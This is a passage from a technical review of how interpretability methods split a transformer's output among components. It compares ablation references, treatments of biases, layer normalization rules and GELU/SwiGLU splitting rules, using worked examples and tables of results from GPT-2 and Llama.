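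However, replacing components with zeros can be a milder test than replacing them with resampled values. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeroing also removed the components that lowered the answer's logit, so that logit could end up higher than in the intact model.

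Some findings hold under only one reference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs from which they were extracted. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling, significant in none under mean ablation, and absent under zero ablation. Repeating an evaluation with a second reference is therefore a useful check that takes little extra work. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which uses CD-T with a mean reference to study how language models handle low-resource languages, repeats its evaluation with zeros as such a check.

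### How finely to cut the network

Hong and colleagues use one method with tokens, attention heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream as the parts. Circuit researchers have no common practice either. Miller and colleagues compared seven studies and found that no two made all the same methodological choices, which included how finely to divide the model. With the Shapley split, the choice of parts changes the credits themselves.

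Let f(S) = S³, and let S be the sum of three parts equal to 1. The output is 27, and by symmetry the Shapley split gives each part 9. Now merge two of the parts, so that the parts are 2 and 1:

credit to the merged part = ½·2³ + ½·(3³ − 1³) = 17

credit to the single part = ½·1³ + ½·(3³ − 2³) = 10.

The single part's credit has risen from 9 to 10, although neither the part nor the function has changed. The ratio rule gives the merged part 18 and the single part 9, which agrees with the credits it gave before the merger.

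| How the total of 3 is cut | Shapley split | Ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 1 | 9, 9 and 9 | 9, 9 and 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 17 and 10 | 18 and 9 |
| 2 in very many thin slices, and 1 whole | 19 for all the slices, and 8 | 18 for all the slices, and 9 |

The shift comes from the interaction among all three parts. Each part alone produces 1, each of the three pairs adds an interaction of 6, and the three together add another 6. The Shapley split divides that last 6 into thirds when there are three parts and into halves after the merger, so the single part's share of it rises from 2 to 3. S² has only pairwise interactions, which cause no such shift, so the single part gets 3 however the rest is divided.

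Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, study the same question for the inputs of prediction models. They prove that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. A nonlinear function of a summed residual stream doesn't have that form. Grouping is attractive in practice because going from 50 inputs to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10¹³. But they see no gold standard for choosing the groups, and suggest that computing several explanations with different groupings may help.

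Shapley credit therefore depends on how finely one cuts the model, and this affects each kind of part in its own way:

- **Heads.** A head scored against a single merged remainder gets a different credit from the same head scored as one of the 144 in GPT-2 small. Adding up the credits of a layer's heads does not give the credit of the layer.
- **Tokens.** A word's credit depends on whether the tokenizer happens to split it. In the example, the same content gets 17 as one token and 18 as two.
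- **Features.** Researchers often describe an activation as a combination of directions from a learned dictionary, and they choose the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary may split one feature into several, which can change the Shapley credit of all the others while the model stays the same.

Explanations of models trained on tabular data similarly depend on how the inputs are represented. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates Shapley values for a model's inputs. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, showed that routine steps such as sorting a continuous variable into bins can substantially change these estimates. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), binning age changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP explanation in a large majority of cases.

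The ratio rule avoids the problem on functions of a sum, because the share of a merged part is the sum of its members' shares. This consistency helps when comparing heads with layers, but it does not guarantee that the shares are right. Merging can also hide large shares that nearly cancel. The parts 5 and −4.9 from the previous section had shares of 50 and −49, and the merged part has a share of 1.

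The choice of parts affects the circuit whichever splitting rule is used. Hsu and colleagues got their best circuit for the name task by treating each attention head at each position as a separate part, and it contained 0.4% of the model's parts. For their other two tasks, treating each head as one part across all positions worked best.

### Where the biases go

In a linear layer, the relevant part might contribute 3, the remainder −1 and the bias 2, for an output of 4. Published methods treat the bias in several ways.

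| Treatment of the bias | Relevant part | Remainder | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source of its own | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Added to the remainder | 3 | 1 | – | 4 |
| Divided by size of linear output | 4.5 | −0.5 | – | 4 |
| Dropped | 3 | −1 | – | 2 |

The proportional division comes from Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, who extended contextual decomposition to image networks. If β is the relevant part, γ the remainder, W the weight matrix and b the bias, the new relevant part is

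Wβ + [|Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)] · b,

computed separately for each entry of the output. Here the relevant part gets three quarters of the bias. Hsu and colleagues adopt the rule and explain that it keeps the bias from changing the relative sizes of the two parts. That is true when both have the same sign: 3 and 1 become 4.5 and 1.5. With 3 and −1, however, the ratio of sizes goes from 3 to 9.

The evidence for this division is thin. Singh and colleagues introduced it because their earlier version did poorly on a deep image network. Their heat maps look less noisy with it, but on their smaller models, this change and a new rule for ReLU had no large effect. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that the division makes a phrase's credit depend on the words around it. If the remainder in the example contributed 9 instead of −1, the relevant part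 would get 3.5 instead of 4.5, even though the part itself had not changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a part does on its own.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) divides the bias among tokens by giving each token one weight for the whole vector, proportional to the absolute dot product of the bias with that token's part. Dropping the biases had only a slight effect in a test that masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the change in the prediction. In the paper's printed example, the order of the tokens stayed the same, but the scores no longer showed which tokens counted for the predicted label and which against it, and the separator token got a disproportionate weight. Without the biases, the scores also don't add up to the logit. Dropping the biases may therefore be good enough for ranking tokens, but not for a signed or complete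 decomposition.

The bias is one more input to a nonlinear activation function, so the Shapley split has to place it in the order in which inputs are added. Murdoch and colleagues put it first in every order. For example, tanh, a function in LSTMs that flattens out toward 1, gives an output of 0.96 for a bias of 1 and an input of 1. Putting the bias first credits 0.76 to the bias and 0.20 to the input, while averaging over both orders credits 0.48 to each. Murdoch and colleagues report improvements with the bias first but give no figures. One can also defend the choice on principle, because the bias is present in every run of the network, so an order that adds it later passes through states that never occur.

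Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, use all orderings of the terms. They argue that always putting the biases first gives them a relatively large share, whatever the size of the other terms. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the function. It does for tanh, but GELU gets steeper over the same range, so the bias gets less when it comes first, 0.84 instead of 0.98.

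Jumelet and colleagues studied how an LSTM language model chooses between singular and plural verbs. For each sentence, they kept only some of the contributions and checked whether the correct verb still scored higher than the incorrect one. They discovered how much the order mattered only after reviewers had read their paper, and their supplement reports both the bias-first and the all-orders results. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with the bias-first result listed first.

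| Sentences | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without its interactions with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100 → 73.3 | 100 → 97.3 | 7.7 → 69.7 |
| Simple, plural subject | 100 → 100 | 7.3 → 32.7 | 65.7 → 100 |
| Singular subject, plural noun before the verb | 91.7 → 90.3 | 100 → 98.8 | 14.3 → 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun before the verb | 100 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 82.7 → 100 |

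Jumelet and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change qualitatively when they used all orders instead of placing the bias first. Both sets of results support the claim that the singular is the model's default, that this default is partly encoded in the biases, and that a plural verb requires evidence from the subject. But the size of the effect changed substantially. With the bias first, a singular subject stripped of its interactions with biases almost never produces a singular verb, while under all orders it does so in most sentences. The paper still describes a "strong preference" for plural verbs in this condition, which fits the bias-first figures better.

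The model also had a male default for pronouns, which looked stronger after the switch. In sentences about two women, the contribution of the subject alone favoured "he" over "she" in 50% of cases with the bias first and in 77.2% under all orders. Leaving out the bias of the final layer, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", reduced the 77.2% to 0.8%, a much larger change than the one from switching the order.

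Results from image networks are another reason not to drop biases. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) found that in some models biases make up most of the difference in score between the top two classes. One can avoid the question by training a network without biases, though this does not help with a model that already has them. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021), training without biases lowered accuracy only marginally and made gradient times input virtually identical to integrated gradients.

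Treating the bias as a separate source keeps the sum complete and avoids dividing the bias arbitrarily at linear layers. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) does this with a separate bias score. Such a score still contains some of the input's influence, because the input determines which neurons are active and therefore which biases reach the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which the bias term alone correctly classified more than 30% of test images among 100 classes. A constant bias term would give every image the same answer and be right about 1% of the time.

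## Splitting layer normalization

Layer normalization is the first nonlinear operation that a decomposition meets, and GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, applies it 25 times at each position. In symbols,

LN(x) = Ax / σ(x) + b,

where the fixed matrix A subtracts the mean and applies the gain, b is the bias, and σ(x) is the normalizer. A tiny constant ε inside the normalizer's square root prevents division by zero. As Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out, one can fold A and b into the neighbouring weight matrices in advance. Only the division has to happen while the model runs, so the whole difficulty lies in one number per position.

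If x is the sum of two parts p and q with N entries each, the squared normalizer in RMSNorm is

σ² = (|p|² + |q|² + 2 p·q) / N,

leaving out ε. A part therefore affects the normalizer through its own length and through its alignment with the other parts. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, work out when this sharing is harmless. Suppose the residual stream stores a token's position and its identity in separate directions. A matrix can still pick out the position after normalization, but its size now depends on the identity too. The interference disappears only if each kind of information always has the same length and different kinds are always at right angles. To see how sensitive a model might be, Menary and colleagues took small models trained on addition and artificially changed the lengths of their vectors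 by up to 10%. In 1% of cases, attention that had concentrated on one token jumped to another.

### Five ways to divide the output

Suppose the input to RMSNorm is (3, 4), the sum of the parts (3, 0) and (0, 4). The normalizer is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, and the output is approximately (0.849, 1.131).

| Rule | Credit to (3, 0) | Credit to (0, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | (0.849, 0) | (0, 1.131) | (0.849, 1.131) |
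| Part-alone, with (3, 0) as the relevant part | (1.414, 0) | (−0.566, 1.131) | (0.849, 1.131) |
| Shapley split | (1.131, −0.141) | (−0.283, 1.273) | (0.849, 1.131) |
| Gradient times input | (0.543, −0.407) | (−0.543, 0.407) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from zero, ε = 0.00001 | (4.494, −2.734) | (−3.645, 3.865) | (0.849, 1.131) |

**Freezing** divides every part by the normalizer computed in the forward pass. Each part stays in the coordinates it wrote to, and merging two parts adds their credits. Within each coordinate, this is the ratio rule. Baroni and colleagues say that treating the normalizer as constant is the most common approach in interpretability research. Hong and colleagues freeze the normalizer when carrying parts forward. Most backward methods also freeze it, as do attribution graphs, which trace how a model's features influence one another on a single prompt.

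Each part can also have its own normalizer. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* uses this approach to separate token from position in the first layer's keys. It divides the token's contribution by the length the vector would have at one fixed position, and the position's contribution by a length that assumes a token of typical size. Neither contribution then depends on the other, but the two no longer add up exactly to the true key. The approach needs a short list of known components, which only the first layer has.

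**The part-alone rule** appears in Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, who extended contextual decomposition to a recurrent network with an attention head. For a relevant part p and a remainder q,

new relevant part = LN(p) − b

new remainder = LN(p + q) − LN(p) + b.

As intended, the rule keeps any information about q out of the relevant part. But it also discards the size of p, because normalization rescales any vector to the same length. A part of (0.03, 0), a hundred times smaller than the one in the table, also gets a credit of about (1.4, 0). The true output is then (0.011, 1.414), so the first coordinate of the remainder must be about −1.4 for the two to add up to it.

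This is a serious drawback when the relevant part is a head's deviation from its mean, since many heads deviate only slightly. At the last normalization, every head's relevant part would have the same length before the gain, so the logits would depend on its direction but not its original size. Kersten and colleagues compared models with and without attention but did not compare normalization rules, so their experiments do not show how much damage this does in practice.

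Hsu and colleagues rank heads by such deviations in CD-T, but their equations don't cover layer normalization. Their general principle assigns to the relevant part every term that depends only on that part. Ax/σ(x) has no such term, because σ depends on both parts. One can create such a term by adding and subtracting LN(p), which leads to the part-alone rule, or one can freeze σ first. The principle doesn't determine which to choose. *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, refers to the LSTM work of Murdoch and colleagues for everything except self-attention. A standard LSTM has no layer normalization, so anyone reproducing CD-T has to take this rule from its code.

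**The Shapley split** gives (3, 0) 1.131 in the first coordinate, compared with 0.849 under freezing, because in one of the two orders the part is added first and normalized alone, which leaves it larger. It also gives the part −0.141 in the second coordinate, where the part is zero. When (3, 0) is added second, it raises the normalizer and shrinks the other part's entry from 1.414 to 1.131, and the Shapley split assigns it half of that reduction. The reduction is real, so attributing it to (3, 0) is not a mistake, but it makes the credits hard to interpret. Some of the input to a neuron that depends only on the second coordinate would be attributed to a part that is zero there, and in a model with hundreds of parts, nearly every part would get some credit in every coordinate.

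**The true derivative** works worst. Scaling x by any positive factor scales σ by the same factor, so the output stays the same and its slope in the direction of x is zero. With a zero reference point, the credits from gradient times input therefore sum to zero, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

Integrated gradients restores completeness. It equals the ratio rule for a single activation function of a sum, but not for layer normalization, because each output coordinate depends on every input coordinate. On the straight path from zero, the output reaches almost its final value immediately, so the slopes near the start are very large and the credits depend on ε, which is included only for numerical stability. Making ε a hundred times smaller raises the 4.494 in the table to 5.744, while the output stays the same to three decimals. A reference point away from zero, such as the mean, avoids this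 dependence.

### What a frozen normalizer leaves out

Removing (3, 0) changes the output from (0.849, 1.131) to (0, 1.414). Freezing accounts for the loss in the first coordinate but not for the gain of 0.283 in the second. If a logit is the sum of the two coordinates, the frozen credit of (3, 0) is 0.849, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.566, because the other part is then divided by a smaller number, which offsets a third of the loss.

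Researchers call such compensation self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much of it comes from layer normalization by replacing the output of one attention head at a time with its output on other text. They report a significant effect on later layers. They also describe a second kind of self-repair, in which a later component's output depends on an earlier one's. If the first component adds 10 to a logit and this causes the second to subtract 7, removing the first lowers the logit by only 3. Freezing the normalizer does not affect this second kind, because it occurs through the later component's input.

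For a component c in a final residual stream r, the layer-norm effect has an exact formula:

effect of removing c = Ac/σ(r) + A(r − c) · [1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)].

The first term is the frozen credit and the second is what freezing omits. The second term multiplies everything else in the stream, so a small change in the normalizer can have a large effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.2 to a logit and the rest of the stream contributes 20. If removing the head lowers the normalizer by 1%, the rest grows to about 20.2 and the logit hardly moves. Removing a head that points against the rest of the stream can instead raise the normalizer and shrink all the other contributions.

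Baroni and colleagues measured the size of the omission in GPT-2 small. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed each attention head's frozen credit for the logit of the correct next token. They then found the effect of removing the head by subtracting its output from the final residual stream and recomputing the logit with the true normalizer. The average gap between the frozen credit and the removal effect was 49% of the average removal effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The gap in the example above is similar, at 50% (0.283 out of 0.566). They saw no consistent proportion between the gap and the effect, so multiplying frozen credits by a fixed factor can't correct them.

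The 49% gap is an error only if the goal is to predict the effect of removing a head's output. The gap also depends on the reference point. Subtracting the whole output uses a zero reference. With a mean reference, the removed vector would often be smaller, and the gap might be too.

Some components affect the output almost entirely through the term that freezing omits. Suppose the stream has three coordinates and there are two possible next tokens, whose logits are ten times the first and second normalized coordinates. RMSNorm turns the stream (3, 4, 0) into (1.04, 1.39, 0), which gives the second token a probability of 97%. A neuron then adds 12 to the third coordinate, which has zero weight in both logits. RMSNorm turns the new stream (3, 4, 12) into (0.40, 0.53, 1.60), and the probability falls to 79%, but the neuron's frozen credit is zero for both logits.

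GPT-2 has neurons like this one, called confidence neurons or entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues identify them as neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights and affect all the logits almost equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons have little direct influence on the prediction. But GPT-2 medium's predictions got worse when Baroni and colleagues set its top three such neurons to their mean activations. The same intervention had no effect in a version of the model without layer normalization, which confirms that the neurons act through the normalizer.

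These neurons can either lower or raise a model's confidence. An online summary by the same team, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, reports that the top three such neurons lower confidence in GPT-2 small but raise it in GPT-2 XL, where their effect is about ten times weaker. A neuron could raise confidence by cancelling part of the residual stream, which would make the normalizer smaller. Someone who froze the normalizer while looking for the circuit behind a model's confidence would miss both kinds of neuron.

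### The case for freezing during attribution

In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) treat omitting self-repair as an advantage. Their method saves each normalizer during the forward pass. In the backward pass, it divides the gradient by the saved value without differentiating through the normalizer.

The argument uses an example from the philosophy of causation. Two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill. Both soldiers are responsible, even though removing one shot would change nothing. By the same reasoning, a component that contributed to the output should get credit even if something else would have made up for its absence. If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo and later died of cancer, cancer would still not be a cause of his actual death. Similarly, a component that contributes only after another is removed should get no credit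 for the original output.

Edin and colleagues make this argument about self-repair in attention, where softmax shifts weight to other positions, but it also applies to layer normalization. In the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), the second coordinate reaches 1.414 only if the first part is removed. Freezing uses the normalizer from the actual run, where the coordinate was 1.131. The argument fails for confidence neurons, because they affect the output by changing the normalizer in the actual run, not just in a hypothetical one. Freezing is therefore well suited to components that write content, but not to those that set its scale.

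The experiments support freezing the normalizer when it is combined with halving the gradient at every product of two variables. Edin and colleagues tested seven language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on six datasets. They replaced tokens in order of credit and measured the change in output, assuming that replacing important tokens should change it most. The combination gave substantially better results than gradient times input, and it helped much more than either change did separately.

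Results are more mixed for TransformerLRP, an older method that freezes the attention patterns as well as the normalizers. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, it outperformed gradient times input on five of the seven models and did worse on Llama 8B and Qwen 1.5B.

### Models that run without layer normalization

Freezing a model's normalizers would involve no approximation if they were constants. Heimersheim produced a model with constant normalizers in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) by training GPT-2 small on another 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues extended the approach to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

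They replace the standard deviation in each normalization with its average over many tokens. Replacing them all at once damages the model beyond repair, so they replace one at a time and train for a while after each step. They begin with the normalizations before the MLPs, then replace those in the attention blocks, and then the final one. They also add a training objective that makes the residual stream's standard deviation more similar across positions, so that a constant divisor fits better.

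The table gives the loss on held-out web text, where lower is better. Both versions of each model received the same amount of extra training.

| Model | With layer normalization | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

A difference of 0.025 means that the model gives the correct next token about 2.5% less probability, as a geometric mean. Longer training did not close the gap. On the Pile, a more varied text collection, the XL model without layer normalization had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median sequence was only slightly worse, at 1.09 compared with 1.01. The high average came from a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident.

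In the small model without layer normalization, the gap between frozen credit and removal effect necessarily fell from 49% to exactly zero, because the two are the same calculation when the normalizer is constant. The gap was 58% in the model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization, so extra training alone did not close it.

These credits are exact for the new model, but that model differs somewhat from the original. GPT-2 medium became more confident without layer normalization, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the reason. The vector of a text's first token also changed. With normalization, it grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens, while without normalization it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads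 that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token dropped from 55% to 45%. Findings from the new models are therefore hypotheses about the original ones. The length of the first token's vector is also a reason not to freeze the normalizer of an ordinary model at one average value for all positions, since the forward pass supplies the right value for each.

Removing layer normalization did not help with every kind of attribution. Attribution patching estimates the result of patching by multiplying the gradient by the difference between two activations, which avoids running the model again for every component. Many researchers had expected layer normalization to be a main source of the method's errors, because the method uses the true derivative. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" kind, replacing the residual stream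 before each layer, and found the estimates no more accurate without layer normalization. They conclude that the errors probably come from the transformer's other nonlinear operations.

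## Splitting activation functions such as GELU

With the normalizer frozen, the parts of a neuron's pre-activation add up exactly. The activation function is nonlinear and acts on their total, so dividing the output among the parts requires a splitting rule. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, so the rule applies 36,864 times at every position.

### From tanh and sigmoid to GELU

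Contextual decomposition started with tanh and sigmoid, the activation functions of an LSTM. In Murdoch and colleagues' method, each function has up to four terms inside it: the current word, the relevant part and the remainder of the previous state, and a bias. An LSTM then multiplies its gates together, and the method can sort the resulting products only if each gate is already a sum. Murdoch and colleagues therefore use the Shapley split, which for two terms is

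credit to y₁ = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

For the terms 2 and −1, the credits are 1.244 and −0.482, which sum to tanh(1) = 0.762. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 even when every term is zero, and the formula does not credit that 0.5 to any term. If the bias b comes first in every order, one can credit it with all of σ(b), including the 0.5. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate at the end of each step, because splitting it did not improve their results.

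GELU is zero at zero, so the same formula applies and leaves no remainder. For the parts 2 and −1, GELU gives 1.954 for the first alone, −0.159 for the second alone and 0.841 for their sum. The Shapley split assigns ½·1.954 + ½·(0.841 + 0.159) = 1.477 to the first part and −0.636 to the second.

The exact split requires three evaluations of GELU per neuron for two parts, but 32,767 for 15 parts. It is therefore practical for a method that tracks only a relevant part and a remainder, but not for one that tracks a part for every token of a long text.

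### The gate inside GELU

In GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), the factor Φ(z) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate on z. If z = a + b, freezing the gate at its forward-pass value gives part a a credit of a·Φ(a + b), which is the ratio rule. In the example, a = 2 and b = −1, so the gate is Φ(1) = 0.841 and the parts get 1.683 and −0.841. Swish, which most recent papers call SiLU, works the same way with σ(z) as its gate. Since σ(1) = 0.731, the parts get 1.462 and −0.731.

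Computing the ratio rule through the gate also avoids the division by a number near zero that makes the rule unstable in general, so no small constant is needed in the denominator. For the parts 5 and −4.9, the pre-activation is 0.1 and the gate is 0.540, so the credits are 2.70 and −2.65. Each is still about fifty times the output of 0.054 in magnitude, but neither can exceed the magnitude of its part.

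| Rule | Credit to 2 | Credit to −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley split | 1.477 | −0.636 | 0.841 |
| Ratio rule, or frozen gate | 1.683 | −0.841 | 0.841 |
| Part-alone, with 2 as the relevant part | 1.954 | −1.113 | 0.841 |
| Removal | 1.000 | −1.113 | −0.113 |
| Gradient times input | 2.167 | −1.083 | 1.083 |
| Softmax over the parts | 0.801 | 0.040 | 0.841 |

Gradient times input overshoots because the slope of GELU is Φ(z) + z·φ(z), where φ is the normal density. Multiplying by the input z turns the second term into an excess of z²·φ(z), which is 0.242 here. In their work on Mamba, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive the corresponding excess for SiLU, z²·σ′(z), and freeze σ(z) to avoid it.

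The Shapley split and the ratio rule differ most when a neuron is off. Suppose the parts are 2 and −5, so that the pre-activation is −3 and the output is −0.004. Because the gate is almost closed, the ratio rule gives the parts only 0.003 and −0.007. The Shapley split gives them 0.975 and −0.979, because the first part would have activated the neuron if the second had not suppressed it. The tiny credits are reasonable for explaining what produced the model's output, since this neuron added almost nothing to it. But the ratio rule would give a head that mainly keeps neurons off almost no credit for doing so.

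### DePass and the softmax over parts

Hong and colleagues keep each neuron's activation from the forward pass, as the ratio rule does, but divide it with a softmax. If part m supplies aₘ of the pre-activation, its share of the output is

exp(aₘ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ).

For the parts 2 and −1, the softmax shares are 95.3% and 4.7%, so the second part gets a credit of 0.040 even though it lowered the neuron's output from 1.954 to 0.841. Softmax shares are always positive, so every part gets credit of the same sign as the output. If the parts are 1 and −2, the output is −0.159, and the positive part gets a credit of −0.151.

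Parts equal to zero also get credit, because exp(0) = 1. Adding ten parts of zero to the example cuts the first part's credit from 0.801 to 0.350, while the ten zeros together get 0.474. This breaks the axiom that an inactive part gets no credit. In a decomposition by token, the part for a later token is zero at every earlier position, so the formula as written credits tokens that the model has not yet processed at that position. When all the parts are small, the rule splits the credit almost equally, whatever their signs. For example, parts of 0.02 and −0.01 get about 51% and 49%.

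Hong and colleagues nonetheless found that softmax ranked tokens better than two alternatives. One subtracts the smallest contribution from every contribution and then divides the activation's output in proportion to the results, which would give 0.841 and 0 in the example. The other, which they call linear-weighted, decomposes the activation linearly and appears to be the ratio rule. They tested Llama 2 7B on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". They masked either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others, and measured the change in the correct answer's probability as a percentage of its original value.

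| Test | Softmax | Minimum subtracted | Linear-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the top 10% (higher is better) | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Mask the top 20% | 87.1 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Mask the top 50% | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Keep only the top 50% (lower is better) | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.3 |
| Keep only the top 80% | 56.8 | 68.8 | 80.7 |
| Keep only the top 90% | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

The differences are large, though they come from one model and one dataset. They also reflect only how each rule ranks the tokens, so a rule can do well and still get the signs and sizes of its scores wrong. The tests that keep the top tokens count any change in probability as a loss, so a rule would be penalized for correctly giving a token a negative score if masking that token raised the probability of the correct answer.

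Hong and colleagues call the softmax rule heuristic and do not explain why it works better. One possible reason is that a linear split can carry large credits of opposite sign from layer to layer, whereas no softmax credit can exceed the neuron's activation. The softmax rule is reasonable for ranking tokens but poor for circuit analysis that must separate components that support an answer from those that oppose it.

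### Gated MLPs

In a gated MLP with SwiGLU, each neuron computes SiLU(u)·v, where u and v are two different projections of the same input. Freezing the gate inside SiLU leaves σ(u)·u·v, and both u and v are sums over the parts, so a second product still needs splitting. The equal split, which papers on LRP call the half rule, credits part j with

σ(u) · ½(uⱼv + uvⱼ).

Suppose the first part supplies 2 to u and 1 to v, and the second supplies −1 to u and 2 to v. Then u = 1, v = 3 and the output is 0.731 × 3 = 2.193.

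| Treatment | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, with σ(u) frozen | 2.559 | −0.366 | 2.193 |
| All credit through v, with SiLU(u) frozen | 0.731 | 1.462 | 2.193 |
| All credit through u, with σ(u) and v frozen | 4.386 | −2.193 | 2.193 |
| Shapley split | 2.246 | −0.053 | 2.193 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.739 | −0.546 | 2.193 |
| Gradient times input, with only σ(u) frozen | 5.117 | −0.731 | 4.386 |

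The last row shows why the product needs its own rule. Arora, Wu and colleagues prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that halving the gradient corrects the total. With σ(u) frozen, doubling the input quadruples the output, so by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives exactly twice the output. Without the correction, credit doubles at every gated MLP along a path, so a path through ten of them would get 1,024 times the correct amount.

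The proof fixes the total credit but not how to divide it. The first five rows all add up correctly, yet they disagree even on the sign of the second part's credit. If v is the content and SiLU(u) only controls how much of it passes, the second part should get 1.462 because it supplied two thirds of the content. If the gate counts equally, the second part's credit is negative because its negative effect on u outweighs its contribution to v. Integrated gradients, applied to the whole neuron, sends 55% of the credit through u and 45% through v in this example, because SiLU curves along the path from zero. The equal split is close to this result but not identical.

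Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the equal split in Mamba partly because it stays closer to the direction of the true gradient. Arora and colleagues adopt it for Llama without testing another complete rule, so its advantage in gated MLPs is supported only by the conservation argument and by results from other architectures. Hong and colleagues give equations for the softmax rule in an MLP with a single input matrix, but the Llama and Qwen models they test have two, and the equations do not specify which projection sets the shares.

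### Integrated gradients in feed-forward blocks

Many studies of how tokens influence one another inside a transformer used to leave out the MLP, also called the feed-forward network, because its activation function does not split additively. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) included the MLP by using integrated gradients. At each neuron, they treat GELU as a function that takes n inputs, one per token, and applies the activation to their sum. They set the baseline to zero and pass the resulting credits through the MLP's second matrix. This gives each token a vector, whose length measures the token's influence.

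Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integral numerically and reported that the analysis would take a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. But for a sum with a zero baseline, the integral equals the ratio rule, so it is enough to multiply each part by Φ(z), where z is the pre-activation. This also narrows the difference they draw between their exact method and DecompX, which they describe as using a coarse linear approximation. Any rule that multiplies all the parts by one number and reproduces the neuron's output must multiply by GELU(z)/z. They list SwiGLU among the functions their method covers, but SwiGLU has two summed inputs, so the formula for a single sum covers only its Swish factor.

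They also compared integrated gradients with the Shapley split on BERT-tiny, a very small language model. For a text of 15 tokens, the Shapley split took more than 15 minutes, even in two versions that sample combinations instead of trying them all. Integrated gradients took less than a second. On ten short inputs, the two methods gave similar estimates of how much each MLP reordered the tokens' influence. These estimates average over many neurons and tokens, so the methods could still differ greatly at individual neurons, such as those that are off.

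The method showed that MLPs in BERT and GPT-2 strengthen links between pieces of a word and between the words of a compound, such as "soap" and "opera". The residual connection and layer normalization then cancel much of this effect.

Later work has applied integrated gradients to larger blocks. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) attribute separately across the attention and MLP blocks in BERT, then compare the combined result with an attribution across the whole layer. On 1,700 sentences, changing the MLP's baseline from zero to the output of attention at its own baseline changed the mismatch between the two results by at most about 0.001. The attention baseline mattered more. This test measures only whether integrated gradients gives consistent results at two scales, so the choice between these two MLP baselines may still matter when comparing credits with the effects of interventions.

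### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder avoids splitting neurons. It is a separately trained network that approximates an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training objective penalizes errors in reproducing those outputs, as well as the number and strength of active features.

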